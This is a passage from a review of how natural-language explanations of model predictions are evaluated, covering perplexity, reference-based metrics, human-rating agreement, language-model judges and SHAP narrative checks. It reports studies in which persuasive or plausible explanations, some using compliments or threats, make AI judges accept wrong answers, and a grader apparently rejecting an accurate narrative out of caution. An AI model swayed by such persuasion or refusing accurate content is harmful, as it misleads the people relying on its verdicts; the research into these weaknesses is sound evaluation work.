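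In an appendix, Cedro and Martens themselves object to relative changes because a template's perplexity is so low that a small rise looks large as a percentage. There they report the rise in perplexity points instead. By that measure, shuffling affects the narratives more than the templates on all six datasets. However, points have the opposite bias, since a 10% rise is 1.5 points for the loan narrative and only 0.5 for the description. The relative change is easier to justify because equal percentage rises in perplexity correspond to equal increases in average surprise per token.

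*Sequentiality*, an earlier measure of narrative flow, has been tested to some extent against human judgment. It compares how predictable each sentence is from the topic alone with how predictable it is from the topic and the preceding sentences. *Imagined versus Remembered Stories* (2022) applied it to autobiographical and invented stories. Cedro and Martens rejected it because it needs a summary of the story, which a new explanation does not have.

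*Context is Enough* (Sunny, Gupta and Sreekumar, 2025) compared sequentiality with human ratings of organization or cohesion in about 10,000 essays. The full measure fitted the ratings poorly. One component, predictability from the topic and the preceding sentences, fitted much better by itself and improved predictions that already used features such as word count. But it also improved predictions of every other rated quality, so Sunny and colleagues could not conclude that it measures flow in particular. Apart from its use of the topic, this component is close to ordinary log-perplexity averaged over sentences. The study therefore supports perplexity as one sign of quality in essays of widely varying standard, but it did not test whether a larger rise after shuffling means a better text.

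Dependence on order is not clearly desirable in explanations written from SHAP values, because the values add up to the same prediction in any order. Presenting the most important feature first helps the reader, but a list can do that too. Describing one feature as "softening" the concern raised by another makes a narrative more sensitive to shuffling, but it does so by adding a sequence of events that the SHAP values do not contain.

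Cedro and Martens acknowledge that they tested only models that use tabular data and relied on automatic measures without a large human evaluation. They also note that punctuation and the way a scoring model divides text into tokens can affect any metric based on perplexity. They propose controlled user studies to test whether higher-scoring explanations improve readers' understanding and the accuracy of their decisions.

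## Agreement with human ratings

The usual test of an automatic metric is whether its scores agree with people's ratings of the same texts. Cedro and Martens left this test of their narrative metrics to future work, but other researchers have tested metrics for explanations this way. Nearly all of them tested reference-based metrics, which measure how closely an explanation resembles one that a person wrote, so their results are only indirect evidence about perplexity and word counts.

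### Rank correlation and rater agreement

To validate a metric, researchers have several people rate each explanation, calculate the metric for the same explanations and compare the two orders. Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar the orders are. For n explanations without ties:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and about 0 if they are unrelated.

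Suppose people rank five explanations from first to fifth, and a metric ranks the same explanations second, fourth, first, fifth and third. The squared differences in rank add up to 14, so the rank correlation is 1 − 84/120, or 0.3. Few of the metrics discussed here correlate much more strongly with human ratings.

Raters also disagree with each other. Krippendorff's alpha measures their agreement:

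alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Disagreement puts a ceiling on a metric's correlation, because no metric can predict a rating that depends on which person happened to give it. The ceiling is higher than alpha itself, since averaging several ratings cancels some of the disagreement. A standard approximation for k raters is:

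highest expected correlation = √(k × alpha / (1 + (k − 1) × alpha))

With an alpha of 0.35 and three raters for each explanation, the ceiling on the correlation is 0.79, so disagreement among raters cannot by itself explain a correlation of 0.3.

### Metrics that need a reference text

Five reference-based metrics appear in most of the studies:

- **BLEU** counts how many of the explanation's word sequences also occur in the reference, and lowers the score of texts that are too short. BLEU-1 uses single words, while BLEU-4 uses sequences of up to four.
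- **ROUGE** also counts shared word sequences, but mainly to find how much of the reference the explanation covers. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.
- **METEOR** matches single words, accepts synonyms and different forms of a word, and lowers the score if the matching words are scattered.
- **BERTScore** uses BERT to turn each word into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding text, then pairs each word with the most similar one in the other text.
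- **BLEURT** is a version of BERT that its developers trained, partly on altered Wikipedia sentences, to score a pair of texts directly.

Suppose the reference explanation for the loan applicant is "Her age lowered the risk". The false explanation "Her age raised the risk" shares four of its five words with the reference, so its BLEU-1 is 0.80. The true explanation "Being 22 counted in her favour" shares only one of its six words, so its BLEU-1 is 0.17. BERTScore and BLEURT should score a paraphrase higher than BLEU-1 does because they measure similarity in meaning as well as wording.

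### Explanations of Bayesian networks

*A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations* (Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie, 2021) tested these metrics on explanations of Bayesian networks, which are diagrams showing how some events affect the probability of others. In one diagram, a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm. In another, cloudy weather affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler runs, and either can make the grass wet. The researchers recruited 85 people through social media to explain three such diagrams in their own words.

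Another 56 people rated the explanations from 1 to 7 for informativeness (how relevant the information is) and clarity. The researchers used the explanations rated highest on both as references.

BLEU-4 had a rank correlation of only 0.13 with human ratings of informativeness and 0.10 with ratings of clarity. BLEURT had the highest correlations, 0.39 and 0.34, although its correlation with informativeness varied from 0.25 on one diagram to 0.58 on another. Agreement between raters (alpha) was 0.38 for informativeness and 0.32 for clarity. With three raters, that level of agreement limits the correlation a metric can reach to approximately 0.80 for informativeness and 0.76 for clarity, so BLEURT's correlations were about half the maximum.

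Those figures come from a filtered set. Clinciu and colleagues counted ratings of 5 or more as good and lower ratings as bad, and dropped an explanation if the numbers of good and bad ratings differed by at most one. This left 142 of the 250 collected explanations. The filter can drop an explanation on which raters almost agree, such as one rated 4, 5 and 5, yet keep one on which they differ more, such as one rated 1, 1 and 4.

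The filter raised alpha, as Clinciu and colleagues intended. It probably also raised the metrics' correlations, because clearly good and clearly bad explanations are easier to rank than middling ones. The published correlations may therefore be higher than they would be for explanations in general, and developers are most likely to need a metric for the explanations that raters disagree about.

The human ratings of clarity and informativeness had a correlation of 0.82, much higher than any metric's correlation with either rating. Clear explanations may usually have been informative too, or the raters may have formed one overall impression and used it for both answers. A few explanations did receive different ratings for the two qualities.

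| Explanation | Informativeness | Clarity | BLEU-1 | BERTScore | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The alarm is triggered by a burglary or an earthquake." | 7 | 7 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| "The grass is getting wet." | 1.5 | 7 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| "Subsidy and harvest independently affect cost. Cost affects buys." | 6 | 2.5 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| "The harvest and subsidy contribute to the cost, cost then buys??" | 2 | 1.5 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
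| "Sensors = Alarm = prevention or ALERT." | 1 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

"The grass is getting wet" is perfectly clear, but it states the outcome without any of the causes. BLEURT gives it a low score, consistent with its low informativeness. The two explanations about the harvest describe the same diagram, yet the garbled one has a much higher BLEU-1 score than the informative one. BLEURT scores the informative one higher, and BERTScore gives the two nearly the same score.

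These explanations differ from the ones a developer would want to score because people wrote them and each describes a whole diagram instead of a single prediction. A language model would make fewer grammatical mistakes but probably more mistakes that are hard to notice.

### Explanations of answers about images and tweets

*e-ViL* (Kayser et al., 2021) is a much larger study of explanations that models wrote for their own answers about images. Four models each explained 300 of their correct answers on each of three datasets, which gave 3,600 explanations. Raters first answered each question themselves, then judged whether the explanation justified the answer, choosing from "yes", "weak yes", "weak no" and "no". The researchers discarded ratings from anyone who got the question wrong, which left 3,566 explanations with at least one valid rating.

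The highest overall correlation with the ratings was 0.293, for BERTScore. Correlations were higher on VQA-X, a dataset of fairly simple questions about photographs, where METEOR reached 0.438. They were lowest on VCR, which asks what people in film scenes are doing or might do next. The best metric on VCR reached 0.138, and BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr (another measure of shared word sequences) had no statistically significant correlation.

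Kayser and colleagues suggest that people can explain the more speculative VCR answers in more ways. In their example of a question about whether a girl is happy, one explanation might mention her smile and another the goal her team has just scored. Both could be correct but share few words.

The raters also recorded what was wrong with each explanation. Depending on the dataset, they found 7% to 13% of explanations nonsensical, 20% to 21% untrue to the image and 15% to 31% insufficient to justify the answer. Broken language was the least common fault, even with models from 2021, so a measure of fluency would have missed most of the problems.

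In *Chain of Explanation*, Huang, Kwak and An (2023) studied explanations of why a tweet is hateful when it contains no openly hateful words. They first recruited crowdworkers, whose alpha was only 0.14. They then hired three experienced research assistants and applied the filter from the Bayesian network study, which removed 32 of the 100 explanations. Alpha rose to 0.35, but it is unclear how much of the rise came from the better raters and how much from the easier set of explanations.

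| Metric | Bayesian networks: informativeness | Images: justifies the answer | Hateful tweets: informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| METEOR | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| BERTScore | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| BLEURT | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

BLEURT's correlation of 0.50 on hateful tweets is the highest in the table, but it is based on 68 explanations. A 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.3 to 0.66, which overlaps the range for BLEU-1. METEOR has the lowest correlation on Bayesian networks and almost the highest on images, so a metric that works on one kind of explanation may fail on another.

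Research on other kinds of text has found the same inconsistency. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of how researchers validate text metrics, reports that studies often find no correlation with human ratings, or find correlations that vary between studies. Correlations can also be much higher than those in the table. In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026), which evaluates text for claims processing, BERTScore's correlations with human judgments ranged from 0.54 to 0.68, depending on the coefficient.

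### Grammar, sufficiency and changes over time

A single overall correlation can hide which quality a metric tracks. In *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to rate several qualities of each explanation separately, from 1 to 3. These included sufficiency, which meant showing why the input led to the output, and conciseness, which meant selecting the relevant evidence without padding. On commonsense questions, BLEU and BERTScore were consistent with the grammar ratings but often disagreed with the ratings for sufficiency and conciseness. A noticeable share of the explanations with low BLEU scores got good ratings.

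Grammar ratings were easy to predict, since five of the six systems averaged at least 2.88 out of 3. Sufficiency varied more, from 1.57 to 2.40, and would have been more useful to predict.

*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) examined a different kind of explanation, in which a system answers a question and picks out the Wikipedia sentences that support its answer. In the study, 75 crowdworkers rated the output of ten systems from a public leaderboard and five artificial ones. The leaderboard ranks systems by scores for how well their answers and chosen sentences match the ones people had marked as correct. Most correlations between such scores and the crowdworkers' ratings were below 0.5.

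Schuff and colleagues also grouped the systems by submission date. The correlation between the main leaderboard score and the human ratings fell from moderately positive in the early groups to negative in some later ones. They attribute this to developers optimising for the score, an effect known as Goodhart's law. The evidence is weak because there were only ten real systems, spread over several years, so each group contains only a few.

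### Perplexity and word counts against ratings

Few studies directly test surface statistics against human ratings. No published study appears to report how distinct-n or type-token ratio correlates with people's ratings of individual explanations of predictions. There also appears to be no such study of perplexity for explanations written from feature attributions.

The closest test of perplexity uses reasoning that language models write before giving an answer. *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) had five experts mark errors in such reasoning, including contradictions, missing steps and arithmetic mistakes, and compared 18 automatic measures with their judgments. One group of measures contained a grammar classifier and two versions of perplexity computed with GPT-2 large.

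They used Somers' D, a correlation that suits yes-or-no judgments. A value of 0.2 means that, ignoring ties, a text without an error scores better than a text with one about 60% of the time. The figures below are the highest significant correlations between any measure in the group and any type of error.

| Dataset | Perplexity and grammar group | Group comparing the reasoning with the problem |
|---|---|---|
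| DROP (questions about a passage) | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −0.18 | 0.39 |
| e-SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| COSMOS-QA (commonsense questions) | −0.21 | 0.56 |
| SemEVAL (commonsense questions) | 0.52 | 0.34 |

On GSM8K and COSMOS-QA, the group of perplexity and grammar metrics tended to give better scores to reasoning with errors. The group did well on e-SNLI and SemEVAL, so these metrics are sometimes informative, but a developer could not know in advance when. The other group of metrics, which mostly measures how well the reasoning matches the problem's text but includes one measure of repetition, did better on four of the five datasets.

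Taking the highest value across error types makes both groups look better than they would in ordinary use. The table also doesn't separate perplexity from grammar. In another test, Golovneva and colleagues inserted increasing numbers of errors into mathematical solutions, for example by changing an operation or shuffling the numbers. The perplexity and grammar scores hardly changed.

Cai and colleagues collected both surface statistics and human ratings, but only for groups of explanations. Their placebo explanation had the lowest perplexity and the highest distinct-1 (0.82) and distinct-2 (0.99), but people found it the least readable of the five types they rated, at 3.23 out of 5. It scored 1.96 for whether it read as reasoning for the answer, while the explanations that supported their answers averaged 4.54. A comparison of five types cannot establish a general correlation, and the placebo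 was a single fixed text.

In the results from Li and colleagues on commonsense questions, ranking the six systems by distinct-2 gives nearly the same order as ranking them by sufficiency, with a rank correlation of 0.83. On e-SNLI, the correlation is close to zero. BottleSum had the highest distinct-2 on e-SNLI but the lowest sufficiency and by far the worst grammar. It cuts pieces out of longer texts, and one of its explanations reads "People. The inference is that the city is full of people. The." Six systems are too few to show which result is typical.

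Clinciu and colleagues print nine examples with their ratings, which allow a small test of type-token ratio. The four examples with an informativeness of 7 have an average ratio of 0.83, and the four with an informativeness of 2 or less average 0.93. "The grass is getting wet" and "Sensors = Alarm = prevention or ALERT" both have a ratio of 1.00 because they are too short to repeat a word. The informative examples are mostly longer, so length probably explains the difference. Nine texts are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the researchers chose these to illustrate extremes.

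Recent work has not established whether perplexity or word counts agree with human ratings of explanations. *Exploring the features used for summary evaluation by Human and GPT* (2025) found that perplexity had the highest correlation with human ratings among the statistics it tested. But it studied summaries, and it calculated perplexity given other text, so the score was not a surface statistic. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 12 people ranked 120 explanations of fact-checking decisions by criteria such as helpfulness and non-redundancy. The paper uses these rankings to complement its automatic measures, not to validate perplexity or word counts.

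### Human-written explanations as a standard

Reference-based metrics rely on the human-written explanation being good, but raters in these studies did not always think it was. Kayser and colleagues mixed human-written explanations in with generated ones, and raters chose "no" or "weak no" for between 9% and 17% of the human-written ones, depending on the dataset. In Huang and colleagues' study of hateful tweets, the references averaged 4.53 out of 7 for clarity, barely more than the best system's 4.34.

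Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, measured the quality of human-written explanations by how much they helped a language model answer questions. They trained one version of the model, T5, on questions alone and another on questions with explanations. The table shows the proportion of correct answers.

| Dataset | No explanations | Explanations only when answering | Explanations in training and when answering |
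|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| CoS-E v1.0 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| e-SNLI | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| ComVE | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.95 |

Without training on explanations, the model performed better when given ECQA's explanations and much worse when given those from e-SNLI and ComVE. Yao and colleagues suspect that the many negations in some explanations caused the worse results. After training with explanations, the model performed better on all five datasets, though the gains varied widely.

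This test measures how useful the explanations are to a small language model, and Yao and colleagues warn that people may judge the same explanations differently. Some of the benefit could also come from label leakage. ECQA's explanations discuss the merits of every possible answer, so they may reveal which one is right.

ECQA and CoS-E v1.11 explain answers to the same set of commonsense questions, but ECQA's explanations average 64 tokens and those in CoS-E v1.11 average 9. This is a particular problem for reference-based metrics because the same generated explanation could get a high BLEU score against one dataset and a low score against the other. Yao and colleagues also cite researchers who wrote some new explanations for CoS-E by hand and found very little overlap with the originals.

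A reference usually gives a person's reasons for the correct answer, which need not be the model's reasons. If a model recognises surfing from the colour of the water, a faithful explanation would mention the colour, while a human reference would mention the surfboard. The faithful explanation would score badly because it reveals the model's flaw.

### What raters can judge

Human ratings have a similar limitation. People who rated explanations of answers about images or tweets could compare the text with the input and the answer to judge whether it was plausible and supported the answer. They could not judge whether it was faithful, because they could not see how the model had reached its answer. The Bayesian network study is a partial exception, because the raters could see the diagram being explained.

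Schuff and colleagues argue, as with the two banks, that if a new system gives the same answer for different reasons, the old explanation is as convincing as before, so its human ratings should not change.

Some scoring rules make the problem worse. The benchmark from Kayser and colleagues gives an explanation zero in its overall score whenever the model's answer is wrong, which they describe as a simplification. This rule prevents a model from getting credit for a wrong answer with a convincing explanation, but it also gives zero to a faithful account of how the model went wrong.

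In the loan example, the applicant's age of 22 counted in her favour, but many people would expect a young borrower to be a greater risk. Raters who saw only her details and the prediction might well rate an explanation that left out her age, or said it counted against her, above an accurate one. A metric that agreed perfectly with those raters would also score those explanations higher.

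## Language models as judges of explanations

A language-model judge is a language model prompted to rate or check a text. It can score thousands of explanations without human raters. Unlike a surface statistic, it can also use the input and the prediction if the prompt includes them.

In *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners about how they evaluate explanations and similar texts. The five from large technology companies said automated judges were almost always their default, because they needed quick results and human ratings were often impractical. The academics were more willing to collect human ratings, and one professor compares them with the automated scores on a small part of the data.

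The interviewees also found the scores hard to interpret. One called "making sense of the score" the most important issue, and another said they checked only a sample of texts by hand, "which is not very satisfactory". Hossain and colleagues then built a tool for filtering explanations by several scores at once. In ten minutes, 16 people flagged an average of 2.4 doubtful explanations or scores using the tool and 1.7 using a spreadsheet-style display, but nobody checked whether the flagged cases were real errors.

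### Rubric, evidence and scale

A judge's prompt contains a rubric (what to look for), the evidence and a rating scale. G-Eval, a method that Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, tested mainly on news summaries, works in four steps:

1. The developer describes the task and defines a quality, such as coherence.
2. The language model turns the definition into evaluation steps, such as finding the article's main points and checking whether the summary presents them in a logical order.
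3. The model reads the instructions, the article and the summary, then fills in a form with a score from 1 to 5.
4. A program averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability that the model gives to each.

If the model gives a probability of 0.6 to a score of 3 and 0.4 to a score of 4, the weighted score is 3.4. Without the weighting, many texts would get the same whole number. The researchers could not see GPT-4's probabilities, so they estimated them by asking for each score 20 times.

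With GPT-4, G-Eval had an average rank correlation of 0.51 with human ratings of summaries, compared with 0.23 for BERTScore. The choice of model seems to have mattered more than the scoring method. With the older GPT-3.5, G-Eval reached only 0.40, close to the 0.42 of GPTScore, which uses the probability that the same GPT-3.5 model assigns to the summary given the instructions and the article.

G-Eval also gave summaries by GPT-3.5 higher average scores than summaries by professional writers, even where people had preferred the writers' versions. A judge with this bias would favour explanations that a language model wrote. But the evidence is preliminary, because the people comparing these summaries hardly agreed with each other (alpha = 0.07).

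### A grader for SHAP narratives

Explingo, one of the systems in Cedro and Martens's benchmark, has its own judge for explanations written from SHAP values. In *Explingo*, Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o for three of the judge's four scores and a formula for the fourth.

| Score | What it measures | Evidence besides the narrative | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether the stated values and directions are right | SHAP list | 0 or 1 |
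| Completeness | Whether all features, values and directions appear | SHAP list | 0, 1 or 2 |
| Fluency | Whether the style matches hand-written examples | Up to five examples | 0 to 4 |
| Conciseness | Number of words per feature | Number of features | 0 to 4 |

The conciseness formula gives an explanation full marks up to a chosen number of words per feature, then lowers the score steadily to zero at twice that number.

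Zytek and colleagues tested the accuracy and completeness scores on 50 narratives each, some with deliberate errors, and both agreed with human labels 96% of the time. The accuracy grader accepted one of 16 inaccurate narratives and rejected one of 34 accurate ones. With an earlier prompt, it often missed a wrong direction if the number beside it was correct, so the researchers added an instruction to check for this. They kept revising the prompts on the same narratives until agreement reached at least 95%, so the 96% probably overstates agreement on new ones.

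The grader made mistakes on other narratives. One set, about PDF files that might contain malware, used comparisons such as "the larger file size" and got an average accuracy of zero. The grader had the size of the file being described but no information about other files, so it could not check whether the file was large.

Another narrative stated that a mushroom's broad gills and lack of odour made it more likely to be poisonous. Both SHAP values were positive, so the statement was accurate, but the grader rejected it. Zytek and colleagues speculate that GPT-4o graded cautiously because the subject was dangerous. It may also have relied on general knowledge instead of the SHAP list, since a sample narrative from the same dataset treats the lack of odour as a sign of safety. A judge that relied on general knowledge might also reject the true statement that the loan applicant's age of 22 counted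 in her favour.

Adding the scores together can also hide a drop in accuracy from a developer who looks only at the total. Explingo weights the four scores equally, for a maximum total of 16. Adding one hand-written example to the prompt that generates the narratives raised the average total from 11.3 to 14.2. Fluency and conciseness improved, but accuracy fell from 4.0 to 3.3 out of 4. Some of that drop may come from the grader's own mistakes.

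### How well judges agree with people

*ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans* (Huang, Kwak and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test in which the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT rated 300 human-written explanations for informativeness and clarity on a scale from 1 to 7. The correlations between its ratings and those of trained research assistants ranged from 0.64 to 0.89. The researchers then grouped the ratings into two or three levels and measured agreement with the F1 score, for which 1 is perfect. Agreement was highest for the clarity of explanations of fact-checks.

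| Number of levels | ChatGPT | Always choosing the most common level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 7 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT agrees with people better on coarser scales. But the simple rule in the last column also scores higher as the scale gets coarser, and ChatGPT's lead over it stays between 0.06 and 0.09. On explanations of hateful posts, ChatGPT did no better than the rule with two levels. Its lead was much larger on explanations of logical relations, reaching 0.35 with seven levels.

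Newer judges have mixed results too. *XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4's ratings of four text explanations of customer-churn predictions with those of 48 people. The explanations came from SHAP and from a method that describes what would change the prediction. The rank correlation between the model's and the people's average ratings was 0.69 over 32 pairs, one for each explanation on each of eight qualities.

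That correlation may partly reflect differences between the qualities. If people and GPT-5.4 both rate explanations higher for clarity than for actionability, their ratings will correlate even if they disagree about which explanation is best. Within single qualities, the correlation ranged from 1.00 for simplicity to −0.89 for actionability, but each figure is based on only four explanations, too few to be reliable.

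GPT-5.4 also rated the faithfulness of a larger set of explanations. These ratings barely correlated (−0.13) with the results of a test that removes the features an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the prediction changes, but they correlated strongly with how stable the attributions were under small changes to the input. The prompt named the attribution method but did not include the results of either test, so GPT-5.4 may have been rating the method's reputation.

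Smaller studies suggest that agreement depends on the criterion and the judge. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) tested judges on 24 explanations of software failures. The judges agreed well with people about causes and suggested actions but less well about brevity, on which people also disagreed with each other. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) found no significant correlation between three judges' ratings and the results of a user study. Two of the judges agreed closely on trustworthiness (0.86), while the third's ratings were unrelated to theirs. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), judges reached at best fair agreement with a legal expert on 30 documents, too few for a reliable estimate.

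### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

A judge that agrees with people on average may still accept a wrong answer because the explanation given for it is convincing. Cai and colleagues built the JUPE benchmark to test for this by changing only the explanation while keeping the image, question and answer fixed. The main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that often lead models to invent details. GPT-5.4 mini answered 84 correctly and 96 incorrectly, and it also wrote the explanations.

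The 14 judges saw the image and the question but not the correct answer. They chose one of four verdicts, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". Each answer appeared without an explanation and with several kinds:

- **Plain:** an ordinary justification written after the answer.
- **Chain-of-thought:** reasoning written together with the answer.
- **Persuasive:** a rewritten version of the reasoning that uses one of 41 techniques, such as compliments or threats.
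- **Placebo:** a generic text, which Cai and colleagues call "vacuous", with no details from the image.
- **Mismatched:** reasoning written for a different image and question.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Chain-of-thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Placebo | 45.5% | 25.1% |
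| Mismatched | 74.5% | 54.0% |

With a plain justification, judges rejected about 12 fewer of the 96 wrong answers on average. They also accepted about nine more of the 84 right answers, so overall accuracy fell only from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7% for the three plausible kinds of justification. Cai and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results for right and wrong answers separately.

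The judges behaved like an examiner who lowers the pass mark. More good candidates pass and so do more bad ones, but the examiner is no better or worse at telling them apart. Cai and colleagues measured the two effects separately:

- decision criterion = ½ × [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(right answers rejected)]
- ability to discriminate = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(right answers rejected)

Here z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Plain justifications lowered the criterion by 0.39 on average, so judges accepted answers more readily. Their ability to discriminate changed by only 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.26.

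Explicitly persuasive explanations had no more effect on judges than ordinary justifications. Judges could also be misled when they knew the answer. On a separate set of 70 easy questions, they answered 93% correctly on their own, but persuasive explanations lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to about 77%.

The placebo control made judges slightly stricter, so the mere presence of an explanation did not cause the extra acceptances. The mismatched-reasoning control made all 14 judges much stricter, and on average they rejected more than half of the correct answers. The judges were responding to whether the explanation supported the answer, even though their task was only to judge whether the answer was correct.

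Two judges did not become more accepting. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without an explanation and 67.7% with a plain one. The placebo had much the same effect, so the explanation's content seems to have had little influence. GPT-5.6 Luna's rejection rate for wrong answers rose from 28.1% to 38.5%, and it became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it improved with the placebo too. On another set of images, Luna did become more accepting.

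Cai and colleagues ran the judges at the lowest reasoning setting each offered, so more reasoning might reduce the problem. When explanations were persuasive, adding an instruction to be conservative raised the judges' rejection of wrong answers by a quarter on average. The effect ranged from a gain of 22.7 percentage points for one model to a loss of 1.0 for another.

### Surface statistics for the same explanations

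Cai and colleagues checked whether text quality could account for these results by comparing the explanations' surface statistics with their entailment scores, which measure how well each explanation supports the answer.

| Explanation | Perplexity | Distinct-1 | Entailment | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 45.03 | 0.712 | 0.695 | 29.7% |
| Chain-of-thought | 53.33 | 0.726 | 0.489 | 28.6% |
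| Persuasive (writer saw the image) | 60.15 | 0.740 | 0.595 | 29.6% |
| Persuasive (writer saw only text) | 59.05 | 0.735 | 0.597 | 30.1% |
| Mismatched | 52.75 | 0.731 | 0.032 | 74.5% |
| Placebo | 32.25 | 0.818 | 0.002 | 45.5% |

The four plausible types have narrow ranges of perplexity (45 to 60) and distinct-1 (0.71 to 0.74), and only the placebo falls outside them. The mismatched explanations fall within these ranges, but judges shown them rejected wrong answers two and a half times as often.

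(Cai and colleagues describe distinct-1 as pooled over all the texts of a type. But 7,380 persuasive texts of 80 to 100 words could not consist of 74% different words, so the figures are probably averages for single texts.)

Entailment clearly separates the plausible explanations from the controls, but it does not predict how strongly a plausible explanation affects judges. Chain-of-thought reasoning had the lowest entailment of the four, yet judges rejected the fewest wrong answers when they saw it.

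Entailment also doesn't show that an answer is true, because the entailment model isn't given the image. One explanation in JUPE, about a chart of income per person, states that Pakistan's line ends lowest and Ethiopia's just above it, so Ethiopia has the second-lowest value. Those statements support the answer "Ethiopia" whatever the chart shows. If the writer had confused Ethiopia with Vietnam, the explanation would have supported "Vietnam" just as strongly.

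An explanation can even support two conflicting answers. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a model called the relationship between a cow and a sheep symbiotic when the correct answer was competitive. Its explanation also mentioned competition, and the entailment model gave "symbiotic" a probability of 0.915 and "competitive" 0.995. Their contrastiveness score divides the predicted answer's probability by the total for all the options, which gives 0.48 here.

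To prevent label leakage, the contrastiveness score hides the answer options in the explanation before measuring support. This can also remove the reason for the answer. For example, if the question is about the colour of a shirt, hiding the colour words leaves little evidence.

### What a judge needs to see

To check an explanation's content, a judge needs the facts that the explanation describes. JUPE's judges had the image and made some use of it. When Cai and colleagues replaced the images with blank ones for 11 judges, the judges' ability to discriminate fell in 40 of 44 comparisons. Plausible explanations still made most judges too accepting, so a judge that has the evidence may not rely on it.

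The question the judge is asked also matters. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied explanations of requests that fixed rules had denied. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the limit and already owned a suitable home, either of which was enough for a denial. The explanation mentioned only the assets. It was true, but if the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be denied again.

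When Arunkumar V asked language-model judges whether the stated reasons were correct, the judges approved nearly every explanation. A strong judge did detect failures when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. Both verdicts can be right, because an explanation can give a true reason but leave out something a person needs to act on it successfully.

For the loan applicant, a judge would need different evidence for each question:

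| Question | Evidence needed besides the explanation |
|---|---|
| Is the text fluent? | None |
| Do the stated reasons support the prediction? | The prediction |
| Are the facts about the applicant right? | Her application |
| Is her credit amount "above average", as stated? | The credit amounts of other applicants |
| Does each feature's direction match its SHAP value? | The SHAP values, and whether a positive value means higher or lower risk |
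| Would following the advice change the decision? | The model's prediction for the changed application |
| Did these features drive the prediction? | Results of tests on the model |

Explingo's grader is given the SHAP list but no results from tests on the model, so a narrative that correctly copies misleading values would get full marks for accuracy.

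## Whether the explanation matches the model

A single accuracy score for an explanation does not show which claim is wrong. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues developed a feature-by-feature check for prose written from SHAP values. A language model lists the claims in the prose, and a short program compares them with the SHAP table.

### Rank, sign and value agreement

The method has four steps:

1. A language model writes a narrative of about ten sentences from a table of the four features with the largest SHAP values, whether positive or negative.
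2. A second model, GPT-4o, receives the narrative and a description of every feature, but no SHAP values.
3. For each feature in the narrative, GPT-4o records the claimed rank in importance, the claimed sign (whether the feature raised or lowered the prediction) and the feature's value for this case, if the narrative gives one.
4. A program compares these records with the table.

Rank, sign and value each get their own score:

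agreement = number of records that match the table / number of records

A narrative might cover four features and get every direction right, but swap the second and third most important features. It might also give correct values for three of the four. Its sign agreement would be 4/4. Its rank agreement would be 2/4, because one swap puts two features in the wrong rank, and its value agreement would be 3/3, because omitted values are not counted.

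The researchers also had to decide what a positive SHAP value means, so they gave the writing model the values for one fixed outcome, such as winning a football award, and told it to describe every effect relative to that outcome.

To test how well GPT-4o read the narratives, the researchers shuffled the SHAP values among the features before generating 60 of them. The check, which used GPT-4o's records, found an error in all 60, but most probably contained several errors and the test required finding only one. Members of the research team also wrote 60 narratives from correct tables, and the check flagged eight. Seven contained real mistakes or ambiguous wording, and one was a false alarm.

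The table shows the lowest and highest agreement in four runs, each covering 60 cases from three datasets.

| Writer | Rank | Sign | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90–98% | 98–99% | 96–99% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88–91% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Mistral Large | 84–87% | 98–100% | 98–99% |
| Llama-3-70B | 82–83% | 96% | 99–100% |
| People | 94–97% | 97–98% | 93–95% |

All four models got nearly every sign right and differed mainly in how they ranked the features. A shorter prompt with the same data but fewer instructions lowered rank agreement by 13 to 19 percentage points and sign agreement by 6 to 19.

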